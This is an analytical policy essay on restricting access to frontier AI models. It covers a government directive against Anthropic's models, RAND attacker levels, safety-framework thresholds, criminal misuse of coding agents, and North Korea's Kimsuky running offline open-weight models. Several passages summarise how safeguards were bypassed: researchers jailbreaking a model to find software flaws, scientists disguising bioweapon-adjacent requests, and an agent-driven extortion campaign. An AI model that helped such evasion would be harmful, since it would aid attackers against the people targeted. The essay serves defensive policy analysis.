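Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

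The government was worried about Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order came after officials learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable's protections and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic found that much weaker models, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration in the report. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the report down. The government has not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, so outsiders have little to compare Anthropic's account with.

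Nationality was a poor test for this problem. An American criminal can use a method of getting round safeguards as well as a foreign one can, and the order did not exclude Americans. It did require cutting off a security team in a British hospital. A North Korean with a stolen American identity might also have passed a nationality check.

To repair the safeguard, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. It had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

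### One more defender, one more way in

Suppose each person with access to a restricted model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of letting an outsider in, whether deliberately or by accident. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one breach among *n* users is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

With 50 organisations and 100 users at each, the probability is about 39 per cent. With 200 such organisations, it rises to about 86 per cent. Limiting each of the 200 to 25 users would bring the total back to 5,000 users and the probability back to 39 per cent. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a cap on users can matter as much as the choice of organisations.

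Anthropic expects that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" will need the most advanced cyber tools. Caps and careful vetting cannot keep out every hostile user at that scale. On the same assumption, 200,000 users would make a breach practically certain. Such a provider has to assume that some of its approved users are hostile, so it must rely on monitoring and on limiting most users to the less dangerous functions.

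Admitting some members also protects far more organisations than admitting others. If the Linux Foundation helps fix a flaw in the software that runs most of the world's servers, it protects millions of organisations that never had access to Mythos, while a regional hospital that finds a flaw in its own booking system mostly protects itself. This supports admitting the maintainers of shared software first, as Anthropic did, even though the hospital may need help more urgently.

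Leaving defenders out also does harm. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, and Axios reports that many defenders often have their requests refused across the leading models. Attackers who can use an open-weight model don't have to wait for approval.

Strict vetting probably helps most in the first few months after a new capability appears. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards. Its own generally available models have already caught up with some of its restricted ones. On two cybersecurity tests that Anthropic reports, Opus 5.5, one of these generally available models, outscored Mythos 5.1 when run without safeguards.

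Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find in that time. Anthropic says checking, disclosing and patching flaws now takes longer than discovering them. An organisation with a long list of unrepaired flaws gains little from finding more, but each employee it adds is another person an attacker can target. For some defenders, money for repairs would do more good than access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software, and includes patching among its priorities.

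## Criminals and terrorists in AI safety frameworks

AI companies decide how well to protect a dangerous model by considering how skilled an attacker might be, how much money they could spend and how long they would keep trying. They set out these judgments in safety frameworks, which state the dangerous abilities the companies test for and the protections they apply to a model that has them. BIS considers where a buyer has its headquarters, but a safety framework treats a ten-person gang in Ohio and an equally skilled one in Minsk as the same threat, although only the second is in a Country Group D:5 country.

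A framework has to deal with both theft and misuse. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without safeguards, so the company worries most about the strongest attackers. With misuse of a hosted model, it worries more about less capable actors, because a novice may gain a great deal from the model's help, while a state with its own weapons laboratories may gain nothing from the same answers.

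### RAND's five levels of attacker

The scale that Anthropic and others use to classify thieves comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies, then defined five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and five corresponding security levels, SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3, for example, should be able to hold off an OC3 attacker.

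| Level | Typical attacker | Rough upper limit for one operation | Security needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | SL4 |
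| OC5 | Most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | SL5 |

To work out what each security level requires, the researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. For each method, experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation by each class of attacker, OC1 to OC5, was to succeed against an average technology company. Eight methods looked infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that wants protection only from criminals can leave out the defences against those eight.

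RAND groups terrorists with criminal hackers and disgruntled employees in a single level, OC3, and scores each method by whichever of these is best at it. A disgruntled engineer may be able to copy files that a rich terrorist group could not reach, so a high OC3 score is little evidence of what terrorists in particular can do.

The experts agreed more about the weaker attackers than about states. RAND warns that public cases leave out many state operations. It also warns that estimates based on the cost of an attack can mislead, because a state that has already paid for a hacking tool can reuse it for very little.

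### Which attackers the frameworks cover

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has an unusually clear list of the attackers that its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security is meant to protect against. ASL-3 protections are for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The list includes "criminal hacker groups, organized cybercrime groups, terrorist organizations", corporate spies, hacktivists and Anthropic's own employees. It includes state-sponsored programmes only if they use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques".

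Anthropic left out states that specifically target the company, for example with new kinds of attack or by recruiting an insider. It also left out about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state. It reasoned that the models in question should add little to the harm such attackers could already do.

The treatment of insiders is more doubtful. The 2025 version promised protection against employees who have no access to the systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it, and insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any request) was more likely than theft to cause this. But an insider who stole the weights could publish them, which would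 also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaces the list with arguments a developer should be able to make convincingly. For a model that helps with known chemical and biological weapons, the developer should show that "individual users and relatively small teams" will not become significantly more dangerous, and should take precautions against opportunistic theft. For a model that helps with new weapons of this kind, the argument has to cover "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors", and Anthropic suggests security close to RAND's SL4. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, the argument must also cover users backed by top-tier states, and malicious insiders up to the chief executive.

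Those are Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following them alone. It argues that if one developer stopped to improve its defences while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. For its own models that help with new weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use.

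Anthropic suggests SL4 even against top-tier states, though RAND designed SL4 to stop only those states' standard operations. A model that could automate AI research would surely be a priority target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out a stricter standard for that case, meant to stop "top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions". Anthropic does say in its policy that requirements should depend on the strongest plausible attacker, and it promises to research unconventional defences.

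The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorted people by expertise in its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reached the "High" threshold if it gave "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reached "Critical" if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The cybersecurity thresholds described what the model could do without specifying who would use it. OpenAI asked for threat modelling and layered defences, but published no list of excluded attackers like Anthropic's.

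GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Developers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must define a security goal that names the attackers it intends to resist, including non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors". The goal must therefore cover criminals and terrorists, but it has to cover foreign intelligence services only if the developer expects them to be a threat.

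A draft from March 2025 would have required at least RAND's SL3. The final text gives companies more freedom, which makes it harder for a regulator to say that a company's security goal is too low. It also exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one, since a thief would have no reason to steal the less capable model.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic uses two thresholds for the misuse of AI in chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. This threshold is meant for lone attackers and small groups. Anthropic has described the matching safeguards as aimed mainly at attackers with "relatively modest resources and expertise".

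CB-2 concerns new weapons and a much stronger team. Anthropic gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and a team of recent PhDs from leading universities. The team lacks only a specialist to lead the project, a role that a few hundred people in the world could fill. A model reaches CB-2 if it can fill that role from design to deployment.

Anthropic has changed its description of the stronger actor at least twice. The 2025 wording belonged to an earlier threshold that also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

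| Version | Whom the model would help | What it would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | "Moderately resourced state programs" | Substantially improve their ability to develop weapons |
| Before May 2026 | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Significantly help them cause damage far beyond COVID-19 |
| Since May 2026 | "A well-resourced team" | Replace a world-leading specialist on a weapon that could match COVID-19 or exceed it |

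The middle wording appears in *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic called the latest change a clarification rather than a substantive revision. The change seems more substantial than that. Anthropic made the threshold easier to reach by reducing the amount of damage required, but also made it harder to reach by requiring a model to do the specialist's whole job instead of giving significant help.

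The difference mattered within two weeks, when Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but judged that the model had not reached CB-2. It admitted that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Under the previous wording, significant help to a well-resourced team would have met half of the test. The other half was whether the damage could go far beyond that of a pandemic like COVID-19.

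In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also concluded that Mythos 5.1, released in September, had not reached CB-2. The outside reviewers at MCNAIR noted that this assessment depended heavily on labour-intensive tests, and they knew of no automated CB-2 test introduced since May. Labour-intensive tests can be realistic, but they are slow, and Anthropic now releases a strong model every few weeks.

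The safeguards for CB-1 models include classifiers that block dangerous requests. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these filters were off for contractor chats for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August Risk Report and downgraded its February verdict. The 133 million figure is a count of exchanges and doesn't measure misuse. But a contractor who wanted help with a weapon would not have needed a jailbreak, and almost every framework includes insiders of this kind among its threat actors.

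The people Anthropic has caught so far don't fit either threshold well. Its September 2026 misuse report described five cases that could have supported biological weapons development. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* notes that the people involved were working scientists. They were better trained than the novices in CB-1, and nothing suggests that Claude replaced a world-leading specialist for any of them.

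Anthropic could not establish that the scientists intended harm. In one case, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, a scientist used Claude to prepare a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, and Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body. Such research can also lead to vaccines. The scientists had disguised their purpose to get past the safeguards, which is suspicious, but someone with a legitimate project might do the same after a few refusals.

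### What criminals have done with AI

The evidence of ordinary crime is far better. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and extort them by threatening to publish it. Claude did much of the technical work, decided which data to take, examined victims' finances to set the ransom demands, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

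Anthropic could read the sessions, so this is strong evidence of what Claude did. It is much weaker evidence of what the criminal earned, because the criminal may not have received the $500,000 demanded.

The case also creates a problem for RAND's scale, which defines attackers by people and money and was written before coding agents could do this. One person working for a few weeks is an OC2 attacker, but attacking 17 organisations and studying each one's accounts used to take a team. The same budget now buys a stronger attack, and if AI lets one person do the work of ten, a company that planned for opportunists may face the equivalent of a syndicate.

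The same report described a seller of ransomware (programs that lock a victim's files until the victim pays) who had only basic coding skills and relied on Claude to make the product work. The seller charged $400 to $1,200 for the packages. The buyers did not need to use AI, so closing the seller's account would not have disabled the copies already sold.

Amazon's security researchers reported in February 2026 that a Russian-speaking attacker, apparently seeking money, had used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker had limited skills and got in through weak passwords and exposed login pages, but usually gave up on better-defended networks and looked for easier ones. Basic security therefore still worked, but many more organisations needed it.

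Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis of a larger group, 832 accounts that the AI company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them, or 67.3 per cent, had used AI to write malware or other attack tools. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught on its own service, so it probably contains too many careless criminals and too few patient ones.

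Anthropic says in an Associated Press article carried by WDBO that even lone individuals can now create threats that would have been impossible a year ago. The extortion case makes this believable for cybercrime, but it doesn't show the same for biological weapons, which also require materials and a laboratory.

### How little is known about terrorists

The closest thing to a documented terrorist case in Anthropic's September report comes from Yemen. Anthropic found six attempts to use Claude for software connected with conventional weapons such as missiles, armed drones and bombs. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic did not name the Yemeni group, but The New York Times reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the context makes clear it was the Iran-backed Houthis.

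The United States designates the Houthis as a foreign terrorist organisation, but they also govern territory, collect taxes and fire ballistic missiles. Their resources are closer to those of a small state than to those of the garage attacker in CB-1. If the newspaper's reading is right, a designated group tried to use a commercial model for weapons work, but the case provides little evidence about what smaller groups can do.

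Evidence about individuals is just as limited. In June 2025, the FBI said that the man who had bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, had used an AI chat program to look up information on explosives. Terrorists were making bombs long before chatbots existed, and nobody has shown that he would have failed without one. Supporters of Islamic State have used AI to produce news broadcasts, which helps them but doesn't require a model with dangerous abilities.

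The New York Times reports growing concern among US security officials about terrorist networks' use of AI. The officials may have evidence that they cannot publish. Terrorists are also far rarer than criminals, and an AI company that closes an account may never learn that its user belonged to a terrorist group. The short list of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that the danger is small, though it gives no reason to think the danger is large.

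The companies set CB-1 based on tests rather than past attacks because they want to act before the first catastrophe. That is reasonable when one success could kill thousands of people, but it leaves them guessing about the attacker. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people, had plenty of money and university-trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. Aum was a terrorist group, but it resembled the well-resourced team in CB-2 much more than a few people with undergraduate degrees.

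### Where North Korea fits

North Korea's budget puts it near the top of RAND's scale. RAND cites an estimate that the country spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, allegedly 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget. A year's spending would cover 40 to 80 OC4 operations at $10 million each, but not a single OC5 operation at the maximum cost of $1 billion.

North Korea's most successful thieves look much weaker when measured by team size and time. TraderTraitor may have only a dozen or so people, and the theft from Binance in October 2026 came less than five months after attackers first infected an engineer's computer there in June. RAND defines OC3, the level labelled "cybercrime syndicates", as a team of ten experts working for several months. RAND says the definition overrides the label, so a state's hackers can belong in OC3.

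A dozen North Korean state hackers are still more dangerous than a dozen criminals with the same skills, because they can keep trying. RAND's scores describe the chance that one operation succeeds, and RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts will produce at least one success about 64 per cent of the time. A criminal gang would probably move to an easier target long before its fiftieth attempt, as Amazon's attacker did.

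Anthropic's 2025 list includes some North Korean operations and excludes others. A phishing campaign sent to thousands of technology workers is broad-based, so ASL-3 security was supposed to stop it. If the same hackers singled out one Anthropic engineer, as they singled out one Safe{Wallet} employee to rob Bybit, they would be out of scope as a state programme targeting Anthropic specifically. A North Korean IT worker hired by Anthropic under a false name would fall into both categories, because the list includes employees but excludes insiders working for a state.

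Most of what North Korea does with AI also causes too little damage to matter under these frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even the Binance theft of October 2026, at about $6.3 billion, fell far below that threshold. Anthropic's thresholds concern weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, and none of them covers stealing money. Both companies ban hackers' accounts under their ordinary usage rules, but these rules don't trigger the strongest protections.

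The 2025 threshold for "moderately resourced state programs" described North Korea better than the current CB-2 example does. North Korea already has chemical weapons and has used the nerve agent VX in an assassination, but few of its scientists have trained at leading foreign universities. Anthropic could still count North Korea, since the team in CB-2 is only an example. However, a company that designs a test around that team may not measure what a closed state with its own weapons laboratories would gain.

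A company that takes the threat from North Korea seriously therefore has a difficult choice of security level. SL3 should withstand an attack by a criminal syndicate, but perhaps not dozens of attempts by attackers who learn from each failure. SL5 would be excessive, and RAND expects that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that even ASL-3 would take 5 to 10 per cent of a company's employees, which at a 60-person start-up means three to six people working almost entirely on security.

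RAND tells companies to adapt their defences when the attackers they fear don't match one of its security levels. Its list of attack methods includes social engineering (tricking people into giving access), placing a candidate in a job and going through vendors, all of which North Korea has used. A company could defend its hiring, suppliers and most powerful accounts to the standard of SL4 and keep the rest at SL3. It would not need to prepare for an armed break-in.

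North Korea can get around this plan by changing methods, and RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack does nothing against the others. But North Korea's thieves want money, and they can get more of it from a cryptocurrency exchange with careless contractors than from an AI laboratory with careful ones. If the familiar methods keep failing, even a patient team may decide to spend its next few months on another company.

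## Kimsuky's offline models and the limits of denying access

In August 2026, the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky had set up software for running language models on machines it controlled. Kimsuky is a North Korean espionage group that the US Treasury sanctioned in 2023. Most restrictions on hosted models depend on hackers needing an account, which they don't need if they run an open-weight model themselves.

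### What Genians found

Genians spent months examining logs from servers that the group used to control infected computers. The group also used these servers to test malware, manage stolen data and teach itself about AI.

The logs contained traces of Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs that download open-weight models and run them on the user's own computer. Ollama had created the key files it generates at first launch, so someone had started it. GPT4All's folder held a database for a feature that lets a model search the user's documents before answering.

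In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds the passages that best match a question and passes them to a model, which writes an answer from them. Suppose Kimsuky has stolen 10,000 emails from an embassy and wants to know who is travelling to Seoul next month. With an offline model, it could get an answer without anyone reading all the emails or sending any of them to an American company.

The group had also collected software libraries for building agents, speech recognition software and Korean-language tutorials. Genians inferred a good deal from these traces:

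| What Genians observed | What it inferred | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of three programs for running models | The group compared several ways of running models locally | Which models it ran, and on what hardware |
| A document-search database | The group tried to connect its own documents to a model | Which documents, and whether the answers were any use |
| Agent libraries and programming tutorials | The group is developing an AI tool for a specific purpose | Whether a working tool exists |
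| Speech recognition software and a tutorial on it | The group could transcribe stolen recordings | Whether it has done so |

Genians found no training data or newly trained models, and placed the group at the stage of "research and knowledge acquisition". That seems right, since the hackers were saving blog posts on how to get started with machine learning. The inference about a specific tool is weaker, because programmers often download libraries they never use.

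The attribution to North Korea rests on several clues. The attack methods matched earlier Kimsuky campaigns, and the hackers used North Korean spellings even when correcting their typing. The logs also listed a computer's manufacturer as "Arirang", a North Korean brand of tablets and phones, though Genians concedes that this alone doesn't establish where the machine came from.

Nobody else has confirmed the findings. AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026) notes that they "could not be independently verified". Deccan Chronicle's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools For Cyberattacks* (2026) credits Reuters and describes the same Genians report, so it is not a second source. Genians sells the security software it recommends at the end of its report, but it published enough file names and server addresses for other researchers to check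 parts of its account.

The hackers still used hosted models. One of them typed a question in Korean about disabling a reporting feature in Microsoft's Defender security software, translated it into English with Google Translate and pasted it into ChatGPT. A group determined to avoid monitoring would be unlikely to do this, although TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* states that Kimsuky used local tools to evade monitoring, and Genians described privacy as an attraction of local models. The hackers may simply have been trying every tool available.

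### North Korea's own chatbot

In October 2026, North Korea displayed a chatbot called "AI Service System 1.0, Fountain of Wisdom" at an exhibition in Pyongyang. It answers questions about science and technology in Korean and English. A research institute at Kim Il Sung University developed it with Phurunhanul Trading, a company that sells smartphones. State television showed the chatbot on 17 November, according to Kurir's *SEVERNA KOREJA RAZVILA PRVI ČETBOT SA VEŠTAČKOM INTELIGENCIJOM*.

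A banner at the exhibition described the chatbot as "our style" of AI, a phrase North Korea uses for things it has developed itself. New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* reports that the website 38 North, which analysed the broadcast, thinks the chatbot is more likely built on an American or Chinese open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* lists several possibilities, from a model North Korea trained itself to a foreign one with new instructions.

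The broadcast didn't show the hardware, so it can't settle the question, but the open-weight explanation fits the country's habits. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains*, published earlier in the year, describes North Korean hackers reusing open-source projects with few changes instead of writing their own. It also says that some IT workers seek jobs at AI companies, where they can learn the work and may be able to steal technology. One such worker drew interest from about 20 companies in one day, all for AI development jobs.

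Fountain of Wisdom has its own access controls. A classifier sorts each question before it reaches the model, and an on-screen notice forbids "socio-political" questions and makes users responsible for any malicious use. The North Korean government can impose these restrictions because it runs the service, whereas Alibaba or Google could not impose them on a copy of their model in Pyongyang.

### What local use removes

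Once a hacker has a local copy of a model, the developer cannot withdraw it, refuse the hacker's requests or record them, and there is no account to close.

Developers train many open-weight models to refuse some requests. But anyone who has the parameters can weaken those refusals with further training, which takes far less computing power than training the original model. They can also download a version that someone else has already altered.

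When hackers switch to offline models, losing the records of their requests may hurt investigators more than losing the model's refusals. Google learned from requests to Gemini that North Korean hackers were interested in wallet software. Genians learned about Kimsuky's offline work because the hackers left detailed logs where outsiders could find them, which a more careful group would not have done.

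Kimsuky still depends on other companies when it runs AI models locally. It kept malware on GitHub, the code-sharing service, which can delete a repository or revoke the passwords that malware uses to reach it. Genians doesn't make clear whether the AI programs ran on a rented server or on a computer in the hackers' office. If the server was rented, its owner could switch it off without knowing about the model. Victims can also still protect themselves because, as Genians points out, a more convincing document doesn't hide what happens on a computer after someone opens it, such as a shortcut file launching hidden commands.

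### How much hardware a model needs

To run quickly, a model's parameters have to fit in the memory of the graphics card or cards:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish models with 16 bits per parameter. Users can round the parameters to 4 bits each, which cuts the memory they take up by three-quarters and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

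| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Minimum for the 4-bit version, before working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | One 8 GB gaming card |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | One 16 GB gaming card |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | One 80 GB data-centre card |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | Seven 80 GB data-centre cards |

A model also needs working memory, mostly to store intermediate results for the text it has already read. A 30-billion-parameter model with 48 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token needs about 0.2 MB per token, or 6.3 GB for a 32,000-token document. Together with the parameters, the total is just over 21 GB, which fits on a 24 GB gaming card.

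Models of this size are easy to find. The 27 billion parameters of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B take up 13.5 GB at 4 bits each. The Human Rights Foundation describes the model in a newsletter as small enough for high-end computers. Even the RTX 2070 that South Korean researchers linked to North Korea, which has 8 GB of memory, could hold a model of around 8 billion parameters.

A hacker can run a language model without a graphics card, but more slowly. In the simplest design, the computer reads every parameter once for each token it produces, so memory speed limits how fast it can generate text. An ordinary desktop that reads 80 GB per second could produce about five tokens per second from a 15 GB model. In eight hours, it would produce 144,000 tokens, enough for 480 phishing emails of 300 tokens each. A top gaming card reads about 1,000 GB per second and could do the same work in under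 40 minutes.

The largest models need more hardware. Seven 80 GB cards hold the parameters of a trillion-parameter model with 60 GB to spare, and a standard server has eight, which leaves 140 GB for working memory. At $30,000 to $40,000 per card, including its share of the server, the full server costs $240,000 to $320,000. A government that steals $2 billion a year can easily afford this, but it still has to obtain the server.

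### Which chip controls still matter

The November 2026 rule on remote access barely affects such a user, because eight H100s are far below its threshold. The threshold also measures computing speed, whereas someone running one model for a small team is usually limited by memory first.

The licence requirements for shipping chips matter more, because they apply even to a single AI server. A North Korean broker in Malaysia or Singapore would have to deceive a seller or buy from a smuggler. The ban on exports to North Korea also covers gaming cards, but those are sold worldwide and fit in a suitcase. These controls can therefore make it harder to run a trillion-parameter model, but they do little to prevent someone from running a 30-billion-parameter one.

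They also limit how many agents a group can run at once. Suppose Kimsuky wants 100 agents, each using the 30-billion-parameter model above to process 32,000 tokens of text. Several agents can share one copy of the parameters, but each needs its own 6.3 GB of working memory. A 24 GB gaming card has room for one agent and an 80 GB data-centre card for ten, so Kimsuky would need 100 gaming cards or ten data-centre cards. It would need fewer if the agents took turns or handled shorter texts, but a large automated campaign would still give it a much stronger reason to want the controlled chips than phishing does.

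### How far behind open-weight models are

In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on its cybersecurity tasks.

These estimates describe good open-weight models, which are often too large to run on a gaming card. In August 2025, Epoch estimated that the best models that could run on a single top gaming card matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. That estimate is over a year old, but smaller models probably still trail larger ones. A hacker with one card may therefore be closer to a year behind the frontier than four months.

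The lag could grow if Chinese developers lose access to American models. These developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models. If distillation has helped them as much as Anthropic claims, better defences against it would also delay the models that reach North Korea, even if no North Korean hacker lost an account.

### Why export law leaves published weights alone

The EAR excludes published technology and software, which generally means anything its owner has made available to the public without restricting further distribution, such as weights on a public website. BIS's control on model weights, since repealed, also exempted open-weight models because BIS judged that the economic and social benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks.

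BIS could try to change its rules, but a developer might sue. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code as speech. The case concerned encryption programs that people write and read. Model weights are billions of numbers that no human wrote, so the precedent may not extend to them. Even if it did, the government could restrict publication if it had a strong enough reason.

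### Is it futile to deny access?

Kimsuky's offline software limits what access controls on North Korea can achieve. Account bans will not stop the hackers from using AI to write phishing messages or translate stolen emails, because they can download a model in an afternoon and keep it forever, and a year-old model is good enough for those tasks.

But even a few months' delay gives defenders an adaptation buffer, if they use the time to find and repair flaws. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in an exchange's systems, and the exchange can repair 150 a month. If hackers get an equally good model after four months, 400 flaws remain, but by seven months the exchange has repaired them all. The figures are invented and real repairs are less steady, but on these assumptions the two ends of the AI Security Institute's range differ by 400 unrepaired flaws.

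Kimsuky's behaviour also suggests that hosted models are still worth having. The group had programs for running models offline, but it kept using ChatGPT and the AI coding tool Cursor, and it collected libraries for connecting its own software to OpenAI's models. One likely reason is cost. For about $20 a month, a hacker gets a stronger model than he could run on a gaming graphics card, and the provider pays for the chips. If the provider closes his account, he has to accept a weaker model, buy expensive hardware or find another false identity.

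If AI companies became very good at excluding them, though, more North Koreans would work offline, where investigators couldn't read their requests. A provider might learn more by quietly watching an account for a month than by closing it on the first day. Sanctions law makes that risky, because the company would be knowingly serving a customer it must refuse. It would need the government's permission, and it would have to make sure the model didn't help with a real theft in the meantime.

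### Should developers stop publishing weights?

Some people want to restrict the publication of model weights because nobody can take them back once they are released. If a developer discovers a dangerous flaw in a model's safeguards a week after publishing its weights, Kimsuky may already have a copy.

The strongest practical objection to such a restriction is that it would miss many of the models Kimsuky could use. A US law could stop Google from publishing new Gemma models, but Alibaba could still publish new Qwen models. Hackers would have somewhat fewer models to choose from, and American developers would lose users to Chinese competitors. The law also wouldn't remove models that hackers have already downloaded.

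Restricting open-weight models would also hurt defenders. A small cryptocurrency exchange may not qualify for the most capable hosted security models, or may not want to send its code to another company. It can use an open-weight model to search for flaws on its own machines. This gives the exchange the same privacy that attracts Kimsuky to local models, but the exchange has to find and fix every flaw, because Kimsuky needs only one.

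HRF supports open-weight models because they give power to individuals. The same newsletter reports that the Taliban uses tens of thousands of cameras to monitor women in Afghanistan. An activist under such a government has good reason to want a model that keeps no records on a company's server. This argument barely applies inside North Korea, where hardly anyone can download a model without the state's approval, but a worldwide restriction on open-weight models would affect dissidents in many other countries.

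A narrower rule would require developers to test a model before publishing it and withhold the weights if it offered a dangerous new ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without expert help. They could publish the weights once defenders had time to fix the most important software. This would preserve most of the benefits of ordinary open-weight models, which Kimsuky already has. Developers would have to agree on what counts as dangerous, and a hospital that can't patch its systems in six months would still be exposed when the weights were released.

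Such a delay makes sense for a model that is well ahead of every published one. It is much harder to justify once a comparable model is available elsewhere, because withholding another deprives defenders and barely inconveniences hackers. An American rule would therefore give defenders only as much time as Alibaba, DeepSeek or another foreign developer needed to publish something as good, unless those companies agreed to wait too.
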